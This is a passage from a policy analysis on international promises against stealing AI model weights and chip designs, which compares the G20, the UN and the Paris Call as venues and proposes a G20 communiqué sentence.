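If there are six independent attempts at theft, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74. Defences that halve the success rate of each attempt lower this to 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47. A promise that halves the number of attempts lowers it almost as much, to 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. With both, the chance is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

However, a laboratory can test its own defences but cannot see whether a rival has halved its attempts at theft. Defences also work against criminals and against states that have promised nothing. A promise is likely to fail first for the most valuable files, because they are the most tempting to steal. The sceptic is therefore mostly right about a leading model's weights.

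The case for promises not to steal is stronger where defences are weak. Priyandita and colleagues note that start-ups, universities and research centres tend to have weaker protection than organisations that their governments treat as critical. Chip making depends on a long chain of suppliers and design firms, many of which could not afford to keep out an intelligence service. A promise costs them nothing, and even an imperfect one would reduce the number of attacks they face.

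Another objection is that a ban protects whoever is ahead. Critics have said this about the 2015 pledge. It applies more strongly to the draft clause, under which China would promise not to take the two things that it most lacks and that the United States and its partners do best.

One answer is to extend the list to secrets that China wants to keep, such as how it processes rare earths and battery materials. But the longer the list, the closer it would come to the general term "trade secrets" that the G20 norm already uses. Another answer is to reward restraint, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does in principle by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear technology for countries that give up nuclear weapons. China's call at Chapel Hill for shared research points towards such a bargain, but American policy is moving away from one.

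The United States may not always have more to lose from theft than China, or be better at spying. Kurosaki argues that if China's hacking abilities caught up with America's, the United States would gain more from legal protection than it lost in freedom to operate. The same reasoning applies to China as its companies accumulate secrets. Neither country wants a rule while it is gaining from theft, but both may want one once they are equally exposed, when much of the damage may already be done.

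### Where governments could adopt a rule

| Venue | Who takes part | How it decides | What it has on theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | Large economies, including the United States and China | Consensus | The 2015 norm |
| UN Global Mechanism | All UN members | Consensus | Nothing on trade secrets |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies, but neither the United States nor China | Voluntary signature | Nothing |

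The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Its stated aim is to lay the foundations for the safe adoption of AI (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise common methods of evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility for harm, and faster warnings about incidents. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and the Netherlands among the signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

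The Paris Call never mentions the theft of models or chip designs. Its developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which a thief could do. The promise most relevant to theft concerns sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" between companies and governments. If the signatories agreed that a stolen weight file counts as such an incident, they would have a channel for warning each other that includes the companies holding the logs. The Call is less suited to enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

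The UN has the widest membership, including countries such as Iran and North Korea that never accepted the G20 norm. But the African Union's stricter view of unauthorised access has the most support in the UN's Global Mechanism, so a text on stolen weights might expand to cover spying in general. Kurosaki notes that the United States has opposed even a separate group on international law there. Negotiations that had to satisfy Washington, Moscow and the African Union would probably take years.

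The G20 is the natural place for a limited step, because it already has a norm against theft that both main rivals have accepted. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: humans should be able to control AI, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Only the last phrase comes close to addressing theft, and "bad actors" seems to mean criminals and terrorists more than governments.

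Britain also faces resistance to the Compact as it stands. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Even an implied accusation of theft could be enough to lose China's support.

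It would therefore make sense for Britain to put a rule on theft in the leaders' general communiqué rather than in the Compact. The members could reaffirm the 2015 norm and add that it applies to AI models and chip designs as it does to other trade secrets. Washington would have no oversight body to oppose, and Beijing would be repeating a promise it has already made, in words that also protect Chinese companies. The sentence would not restrict military theft or mention distillation, but both omissions are probably necessary to get the two governments to agree to it.

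Technical standards could follow a separate route. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. If these included a minimum level of protection for weights, Britain would have a version of Bucknall and colleagues' proposal to put to the G20 in 2027. Members could discuss it without having to name the thieves.
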